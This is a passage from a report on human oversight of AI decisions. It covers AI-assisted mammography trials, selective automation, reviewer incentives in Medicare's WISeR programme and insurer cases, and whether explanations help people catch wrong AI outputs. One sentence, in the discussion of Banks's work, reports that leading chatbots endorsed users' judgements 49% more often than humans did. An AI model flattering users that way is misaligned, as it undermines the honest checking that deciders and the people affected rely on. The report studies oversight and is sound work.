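For people who are right 70% of the time, this holds until the AI's accuracy reaches about 84.5%. At the observed rates, the two people change 6.6 of every 100 decisions from wrong to right and 7.0 from right to wrong.

A large gap in skill makes this much worse. On the fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of just under 70%, far below the AI alone, and a disagreement rate of 49%, which matches the data. Across the six datasets in Berger and colleagues' *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six. On accuracy, then, the tree appeals mainly to organisations that cannot or will not let the machine decide by itself.

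Combining people and machines helps more when their mistakes differ more. In five of those six datasets, people's answers were more like one another's than like the machine's, so a machine gave a better second opinion than an equally skilled person would have. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a larger study of this effect, covering more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Simulated groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, and when the AI failed, a doctor often knew the answer. The benefit was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses. Two judges who are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no question, but on an open-ended one they agree only if they make the same mistake. Agreement is therefore better evidence when there are many possible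 answers. The tree would need a different tiebreak for such questions, though, because a second doctor might name a third disease.

### Three jobs for AI in breast screening

European Union guidelines recommend that two radiologists independently read each mammogram, but the readings are not always independent. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. A programme that already uses two readers can introduce AI by removing human work, whereas most other organisations would have to add human work. Three large studies have tested this, each using AI in a different role.

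| Study | The AI's job | Design | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaces one of the two radiologists | Both arrangements applied to the same women | 55,581 | 4.7 and 4.5 |
| MASAI, Sweden | Decides whether one or two radiologists read, and marks suspicious areas | Randomised trial | 105,934 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Tags normal cases, and warns a radiologist who has cleared a suspicious one | Observational | 461,818 | 6.7 and 5.7 |

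ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to the first step of the tree. According to AuntMinnie, it ran at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm in 2021 and 2022 with a commercial AI system. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram, and radiologists then discussed the cases that any of the three had flagged, so the researchers could work out what each pair of readers would have found. One radiologist plus the AI led to 261 detected cancers and two radiologists to 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field. This showed that the AI was no worse than a second radiologist. However, the main outcome was cancer detected within three months of the mammogram (HealthDay, 2023), which leaves out the cancers that every reader missed.

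The study also settled disagreements differently from the tree. The radiologists discussed each flagged case, whereas the tree would have sent it to a fresh reader. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that, among the women recalled after these discussions, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI than in those flagged by a radiologist. The AI's flags may have been better, or the radiologists may have wanted stronger evidence before recalling a woman the AI had flagged. In the second case, they could also have dismissed some of the AI's correct flags.

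In the MASAI trial, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so their readings were not independent of it. The trial's earlier results on detection and workload did not show whether the single readings were missing dangerous cancers. Those would show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

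*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, after two years of follow-up. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, despite AusDoc's headline, because the confidence interval is consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The evidence on sensitivity is firmer. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers and standard reading 73.8%, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast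 cancer screening*.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of routine screening at 12 German sites. AI software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal before anyone read them. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Each mammogram still had two readers.

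The alert appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 turned out to have cancer. They changed their minds about half the time, far more often than the veterinary radiologists did. This may be partly because the alerts were rare, appearing for fewer than one in 100 mammograms, and were limited to the cases the software rated most suspicious. Some of the 204 cancers would probably have been found anyway, because the other radiologist might have flagged them.

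The radiologists in PRAIM chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI, and they used it more often on cases that looked normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the 17.6% advantage in detection (interval 5.7% to 30.8%) persisted under several alternative methods. Statistical adjustment protects less well against bias than random assignment does. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

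### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

Radiologists may not need to read mammograms that software tags as normal with high confidence. PRAIM estimates what their reading adds. Among the 154,891 women in the AI group whose mammograms were tagged normal, radiologists recalled 1,905, took biopsies from 82 and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software alone had cleared all the tagged women, those 20 cancers would have been missed, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI and recalls 15% lower.

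Selective automation means letting the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and giving people the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested it on fact-checking. In the first experiment, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements were true, after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each was to be true. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true. When the estimate was between 33% and 69%, people did better than they would have by following it. At 50%, for instance, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the AI, so the researchers let the AI decide those statements. A second experiment compared several arrangements.

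| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Nearly all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference, probably because an estimate near 50% gives them little information. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task.

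Agarwal and colleagues also asked how accurate a statistical rule could be if it combined each person's probability estimate with the AI's. The rule reached 75.3% accuracy, hardly better than selective automation. This is only indirect evidence against collecting a human judgement on every case, because people gave their estimates after seeing the AI's and spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident. Judgements formed separately might have contained more information that the AI lacked.

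The person's share of the work also shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points. Letting people decide every case after seeing the model's estimate would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key, so a difference of 0.4 points means very little. The participants were also laypeople checking facts that anyone could look up, whereas a caseworker who has met the claimant may know things that no model could find.

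Selective automation sends people only the doubtful cases, which gives them more reason to pay attention than if they had to check everything. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon points out that as AI improves, a careful check becomes less likely to find anything, and it costs an employer more to get people to check carefully.

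The method depends entirely on the machine's confidence being reliable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation on 115,973 past mammograms, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for calling a case suspicious. A programme that had relied on the simulation to automate the normal cases could have wrongly cleared some women until someone noticed the problem.

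### Cost, shared mistakes and responsibility

The tree's extra human judgements add a lot of work for an organisation where one person now decides each case. In the worked example, 38 additional judgements produce about four more correct decisions than advice does, or roughly nine judgements for each extra correct decision. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but too much work for a routine benefit check. A screening programme with two readers per case would save labour by switching to the tree, so its experience is little guide to whether a welfare office would have enough staff to use it.

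An organisation can get more from the extra judgements by choosing tiebreakers carefully. In the five studies where the same people had worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into three groups by unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the best group, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest people and by 5.6 for the strongest. With a tiebreaker from the weakest group, the tree did slightly worse than advice for all three groups. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same answers to rank people and to break ties, so luck that raised someone's ranking also made them look better as a tiebreaker. But the direction of the effect makes sense, and it suggests giving disputed cases to senior staff, who would see only a minority of all cases.

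A more serious objection is that nobody looks again when the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. This happens in 6 cases out of 100 in the worked example. The averages from the 10 datasets imply about 10 in 100, because people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. About one agreement in seven would then be wrong. Ordinary advice has the same weakness, since someone whose own view matches a wrong output has no reason to change it. But a check is lost when AI replaces a second human reader who used to see every case. The best available evidence on this point is from MASAI, where interval cancers did not increase.

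That reassurance may not apply in other fields. Screening software can learn from biopsy results, which show whether a radiologist was right, but a system for flagging benefit claims may have only caseworkers' past decisions to learn from. If those decisions treated some group unfairly, the system would tend to do the same, and its agreement with today's caseworkers would look like evidence that both were right. An operator can reduce this risk by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second person who does not know the earlier answers. In the worked example, checking one agreed case in ten would add about six judgements per 100 cases.

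The tree also gives the AI's judgment the same weight however inaccurate it becomes. If the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the tree's accuracy would be 70% by the formula, no better than one person alone. But disagreements with the AI would rise from 38% of cases to 50%, which an operator could notice by counting them each week. Most people in the heart-sound experiment missed a similar decline in accuracy.

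Responsibility is harder to settle. Berger and colleagues argue that the tree preserves accountability because at least one person approves every final decision. An operator can therefore always name someone as the decider. But that person may not have known whether her answer would stand, and the colleague who was outvoted may have to explain the result to a patient or claimant. A matching answer also doesn't show why the decision was made. A caseworker and a machine may both reject a claim, but on different grounds, and the claimant needs to know which grounds to appeal against. The tree is therefore better suited to decisions such as reading scans, where the answer matters more than the argument for it, than to court decisions. Under selective automation, no person judges the automated cases, so responsibility for them can rest only with whoever chose the limits.

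The operator has similar power in the tree, by setting the threshold at which the AI calls a case suspicious. If the AI calls every case suspicious, one person's suspicion is enough to flag a case, because clearing it takes two people. If the AI calls none suspicious, flagging a case takes two people. Thresholds in between have smaller effects. Adjusting the threshold is useful in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, but it also lets an operator change how many cases are flagged without any change in how people judge them.

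## Does the decider need to be independent of whoever runs the system?

The operator that sets an algorithm's threshold usually also hires the person who checks its output, and it sets her workload and appraises her work. She can be independent of that operator in three ways. Organisational independence depends on who employs, pays and appraises her, and on whether they also chose the system. Informational independence depends on how much she knows about the output and her colleagues' views when she forms her own. The third is authority, her power to override the output without a penalty or extra paperwork.

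### One kind without the others

The tiebreaker in the hybrid confirmation tree has informational independence because he judges a photograph without seeing the software's answer or his colleague's. Some forensic laboratories do something similar when a second examiner verifies a match without knowing the first one's conclusion. But the tiebreaker may still work for the manager who bought the software. An outside consultant who reviews benefit claims for a welfare office may not depend on the office for her career, but she may see the system's flag at the top of every file. The manager who bought the software has the authority to override any output, but he isn't independent in either way, because he sees the output first and would be embarrassed to find that the system was bad.

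A decider can also have formal authority to overrule the system but little freedom to use it. Some agencies require caseworkers to write a justification when they reject a flag. If accepting one takes only a click, a caseworker has a reason to accept flags she doubts. Laws on human oversight often require that deciders have authority, but the caseworker's manager determines how much trouble she faces for using it.

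Each kind guards against a different failure. Without informational independence, a decider may miss an error because the output has anchored her judgment. Without organisational independence, she may notice the error but have a reason to leave it alone. Without authority, she may want to correct it but risk too much by doing so. The human-first order provides only informational independence, so it doesn't remove the influence of an employer that profits from one of the two answers. Health insurers are often in that position, because they save money when a reviewer refuses a claim.

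### A Medicare programme that pays companies for refusals

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, began a six-year test called WISeR. It covers a few treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. In each of six states, a private company uses AI to help decide whether a treatment meets Medicare's rules. A doctor can ask the company for approval beforehand. If she doesn't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

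CMS wants the companies in its WISeR model to automate approvals where possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) assigns this review to the companies' own clinicians. Their job is to confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria, which suggests they often start from a provisional refusal.

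The guide also sets out how CMS pays the companies. For each refusal that stands, a company receives

payment = typical Medicare spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. Suppose Medicare typically spends $4,000 on a treatment and the discount is 10%. The company then earns $900 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The quality multiplier depends on the company's overall score for measures such as accuracy and speed, but it never falls below 90%, so the worst possible score would reduce the $900 only to $810.

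But the company can lose the whole payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or later wins an appeal. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this discourages wrong refusals. It adds that companies bear the cost of reviewing resubmissions, that it pays them only once per patient for each treatment, and that it audits their decisions and can expel them from the programme.

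Most of these safeguards work only if somebody contests the refusal or an auditor finds it. In the example, if three in ten wrong refusals went unchallenged, the company would earn an average of $270 per wrong refusal, before its costs. Whether that makes wrong refusals profitable depends on how much the reviews cost and how likely CMS is to expel a company that gets many cases wrong.

CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme. The formula applies to companies, so a clinician on a fixed salary may gain nothing personally from a refusal. But her employer does gain, and it decides how many cases she reviews and whether she keeps her job.

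The doctors requesting treatment aren't neutral either. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) notes that paying doctors for each service rewards them for providing more services, including ones patients don't need. CMS has in effect set one financial interest against another, and no one without a financial stake is involved until a case reaches an appeal.

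Early results don't show whether the payments have distorted decisions. In Texas, company and federal officials estimated that reviewers approved about 62% of requests on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Cohere Health, the company there, says it never uses its technology to deny care. In Washington state, one contractor had approved 47% of requests by the end of March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. These figures don't distinguish wrong refusals from correct ones, and companies may also refuse a request because its paperwork is incomplete.

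Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University found that use of the targeted treatments fell by about 20% compared with other states, as TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports. They could not tell how much of the lost treatment had been wasteful. The fall also doesn't show that paying reviewers a share of the savings caused extra refusals, because earlier Medicare approval schemes reduced spending without such payments. CMS reports that half-yearly spending on one group of outpatient procedures fell from $51 million to $35 million over four years. It also cites an evaluation that found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths under an approval scheme for non-emergency ambulance journeys.

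CMS could learn more by paying some companies a flat fee for each review and comparing their decisions with those of the other companies. With one company in each state, the comparison would be rough, because differences between companies or states could look like effects of the payment. Randomly dividing a state's requests between two companies would be better.

### Refusals in about a second

A reviewer also needs time to use her authority. The clearest documented case of reviewers lacking that time is at Cigna, a large US insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the company's PxDx system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The software looked for claims in which the diagnosis did not match the tests or treatments that Cigna would pay for. It then passed them to company doctors, who could sign refusals in batches. According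 to internal documents the reporters obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients sued in 2023, alleging that the company had refused claims without the individual medical review it owed them. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

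Checking whether two codes match takes much less work than reading an X-ray, which took the veterinary radiologists about three minutes, but nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors' signatures could have added something only if Cigna's matching rule was sometimes wrong, and the doctors had no time to find out when it was.

nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's prediction. Former employees said that those who missed this target risked discipline. If so, staff could disagree with the tool only rarely and at some risk to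 their jobs.

UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Patients' families sued in 2023, alleging that the company had used it in place of doctors' judgement. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the factual allegations were true.

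Speed targets make errors harder for reviewers to find, and agreement targets discourage reviewers from correcting the errors they do find. An operator can remove agreement targets by not appraising staff on how often they accept the system's output. Speed targets are harder to remove because operators often buy these systems to save time. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. The pathology experiment modestly supports this argument, since staff relied slightly more on the AI's estimate when they were short of time. Spatola also describes research in which people who had grown used to direct answers from an AI later missed even obvious errors.

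An operator can calculate from its staffing and caseload whether a proper check is possible. A reviewer who must finish 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. If an experienced colleague needs ten minutes to decide such a case without the system, the reviewer cannot fully check every output. She could check fewer cases properly, but only if the operator decides which ones she may skip.

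The same question applies to WISeR. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, argues that WISeR's human reviewers offer real protection only if they have enough time and the authority to override the AI, as TechTarget reports. Records that EFF obtained show that companies missed the 72-hour deadline for many requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. In June, CMS ordered the company in Washington state to submit a plan for correcting its delays, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. A company with a backlog has a reason to rush its clinicians, though the delays don't show how long they spent on each case.

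### What appeals reveal about the refusals nobody contests

An appeal can take a case to someone the operator does not pay. In WISeR, a doctor may resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and may ask to discuss it with another clinician, but the same company handles both the new review and the discussion. According to CMS, she can use the ordinary Medicare appeals process only after providing the treatment, submitting a claim and having Medicare refuse it. Somebody therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before an outsider will look at the case.

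Data on appeals are better for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that these insurers had reversed 75% of their own refusals that went to appeal between 2014 and 2016. Independent reviewers at later stages overturned more. Insurers could therefore correct many refusals without an outsider once someone asked for a second look, often with better documents.

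Patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of refusals, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't conclude that three quarters of all refusals were wrong. An appeal may also succeed because of a document that the first reviewer never saw, in which case her decision may have been correct on the evidence she had.

To estimate the error rate, somebody has to re-examine a random sample of all refusals. The inspector general did this in 2022 with refusals that 15 large insurers had made during one week in June 2019. Of the refused requests for advance approval, 13% had met Medicare's rules. The two reports covered different years, but both figures could be true at once. Out of 1,000 refusals, 130 would be wrong. Patients would appeal 10, and the insurers would reverse seven or eight of those, leaving at least 120 wrong refusals in place.

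The families suing UnitedHealth wrongly treat the reversal rate on appeal as the error rate for all refusals. They allege that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90% because more than 90% of appealed refusals are reversed, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. The true error rate could be high, but it can't be worked out from the appeals alone.

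So appeals help the few people who use them, but they are a weak check on the system. An insurer could improve the check by paying outside clinicians to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original decisions. The sample should include approvals. Otherwise the insurer would learn only about its wrong refusals and might overcorrect by approving too much.

### Does the employer change the judgement?

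The experiments on the order of work varied what people saw and when, but not their employer or pay, so they can't show whether an employer's interests distort judgement. The most useful evidence on that question comes from two field-tested examples from 2013.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score each offender on two standard risk assessment instruments. The researchers told some experts that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. The gap was smaller on the instrument that left less room for interpretation. None of the experts had anything obvious to gain from a particular score,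 so merely believing that they were working for one side seems to have shifted their scores.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

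Neither experiment involved people checking an algorithm. A clinician who approves or refuses treatment has professional duties and a patient to consider, so she may resist her employer's interests better than an auditor does. But when a machine's recommendation suits her employer, she can easily justify following it. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same cases and the same AI output, but paying some a flat fee and others a share of the savings.

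### The case for keeping the decider close

Separation also has disadvantages. A caseworker who uses a system every day may learn that it misreads the records of people who have recently moved house, but an outside reviewer who sees a few of its cases each month probably won't. The reviewer may also know less about the claimants. Outside review is more expensive too, and reviewing a claim for a cheap blood test could cost more than the claim.

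Separating the decider from whoever runs the system can also leave nobody responsible. If an outside reviewer approves a wrong refusal, the insurer can point to her approval, and she can reply that she judged only the documents the insurer sent her. If the insurer both runs the system and makes the decision, the patient knows who is responsible.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) makes a broader argument about relationships, drawing on research in sociology suggesting that professionals acquire their expertise through dealing with other people and do not simply possess it as individuals. If so, a decider's ability to oversee a system depends on her relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people her decisions affect. A confident output may stop her from asking a colleague what he thinks. Chatbots may make this worse, since one study that Banks cites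 found that leading models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. Developers also need to see how she works, and she can tell them where their system fails.

Banks offers a theory of oversight and does not measure whether deciders with better relationships catch more errors. The theory is still a good objection to the idea that the most isolated reviewer is the best one. But colleagues can also spread mistakes, and a reviewer who hears their opinions before she judges a case loses the informational independence that made her judgement useful to the hybrid tree. An operator can avoid much of this conflict by having her record her view before she talks to colleagues and developers, from whom she can still learn about the system's faults.

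Organisational independence is more worth paying for when the operator gains from one answer. A screening unit on a fixed budget has fairly little reason to want its radiologists to find more cancers or fewer, although recalls do cost it money. It can keep its own staff and concentrate on what they see and whether they can disagree freely. A company that earns money only from refusals is a much stronger candidate for outside review. Alternatively, its clients could keep its clinicians and change the terms, for example by paying a flat fee for each review whatever the answer. That would remove the reward for refusing but reward rushing, so they would also need to limit how many cases each clinician reviews in a day.

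## Do explanations help the person catch wrong outputs?

A person with the time and authority to override an algorithm's outputs still has to work out which ones to override. Many designers try to help by showing an explanation beside each output. In most experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept the output whether or not it was right. They have helped people catch errors mainly when checking the explanation took much less effort than redoing the task.

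### Seven ways to present one output

Suppose an 82-year-old woman arrives at a hospital short of breath. Software processes her chest X-ray and medical record and gives the cause as pneumonia, but she has heart failure. Her doctor could see any of the following.

| Form | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Pneumonia" |
| Highlighted features | The items in her record that affected the answer most, such as her age and white-cell count |
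| Heatmap | Colours over the X-ray marking the areas that affected the answer most |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier patients with similar X-rays, and their final diagnoses |
| Written rationale | A paragraph saying that a shadow on the lung and a high white-cell count suggest infection |
| Arguments for and against | The same points, then her swollen ankles and lack of fever as reasons for doubt |
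| Options without a recommendation | Pneumonia, heart failure and a flare-up of chronic lung disease, in no particular order |

A doctor can learn about the software from highlighted features and heatmaps, and about the patient from signs such as swollen ankles. A written rationale can provide either kind of information, but one written by a language model may not describe how the model reached its answer.

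An explanation might help a doctor catch a wrong answer by revealing a bad reason for it. If the brightest part of the heatmap is on the patient's shoulder, the doctor can tell that something has gone wrong. But a fluent explanation could also make any answer easier to accept. The shadow and the white-cell count are real and fit pneumonia, so a doctor who reads about them may not go on to examine the ankles.

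### Early disappointments

In many early studies of explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people accept its answers more often raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed that advantage by using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

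Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from short written cases and X-rays. Some of the AI's outputs came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. When the model was biased, the heatmaps highlighted areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a clinician who studied them could have seen the problem.

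Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even if it was real, most of the loss in accuracy remained with heatmaps.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

People often have good reason to ignore explanations, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. If an AI justifies its estimate of the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much effort as estimating the whole meal. In simplified form, their argument is that a person checks an output when

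e × V > C

Here e is the chance that the output is wrong, V is what catching the error is worth to her, and C is the effort of the easiest way to check. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it lowers C.

Suppose the doctor would spend up to an hour to avoid a wrong diagnosis, and the software is wrong one time in ten. She would spend up to six minutes on a check that always found the error. She would not spend ten minutes searching the record for an old heart scan, but she would open the scan if the software linked to it. If only one output in a hundred were wrong, she would spend at most 36 seconds on the check, and might not open even a linked scan.

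Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, while the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

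Further experiments varied how hard the AI's answer was to check and how much a correct answer paid. When the AI gave its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people had to trace each step themselves, and they over-relied about as much as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

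The mazes suited the theory unusually well because every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route, but real systems can support a wrong answer with accurate facts, as in the pneumonia case.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from earlier studies. It argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes the system's reasoning, though that may matter to a developer looking for faults.

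Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In 24 it did not, and in 21 of those, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three, the combination did beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the answer and a confidence score, without an explanation. In all five results where people could verify the answer, the combination beat both. The tasks in those five included mazes, trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles. Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they judged which explanations allowed verification, so this neat split is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

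Explanations may also help people verify only some answers. An unbroken route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, software that flags a benefit claim for undeclared income can show the caseworker a payslip, but when it passes a claim, it has no comparable evidence to show. Explanations therefore offer little protection against problems the system misses, such as the unmarked cancers that breast-screening readers overlooked when they used AI prompts.

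### More acceptance without better judgement

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them spot an algorithm's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave an answer for each listing, and the researchers chose listings so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. Some saw a written explanation, and some saw both the verdicts and the explanation.

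| Display | Correct decisions | Accepted a right answer | Rejected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| With written explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| With both | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of correct decisions "appropriate reliance". It rose by about five percentage points from the simplest display to the fullest, because people accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. They barely improved at telling them apart: they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by about 12 points with the overall answer alone and about 13 points with the fullest display. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell across the four displays. That fall could be chance, but there was no sign of a rise.

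This distinction matters most when the AI gets worse. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, then

accuracy = a × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If people kept accepting and rejecting answers at the rates in the table, the fullest display's benefit would almost disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to 50%. It would lead to 56.4% correct decisions, compared with 55.8% for the simplest display. Below about 47% accuracy, the fullest display would be worse. At 30%, it would lead to 48% correct decisions, compared with 51%. People might become more sceptical as the AI's accuracy fell, but most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice a larger decline.

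Even at 75%, the fuller display would do more harm than good, at the observed rates, if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one. An operator that measured only overall accuracy would see an improvement and might conclude that its staff had become better at checking.

When the separate verdicts on a listing agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Showing them made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often in both situations, so agreement did not make an answer more likely to be right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a working system, disagreement might be a useful warning, but people would need to know how often it accompanied an error.

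### Written reasoning for radiologists

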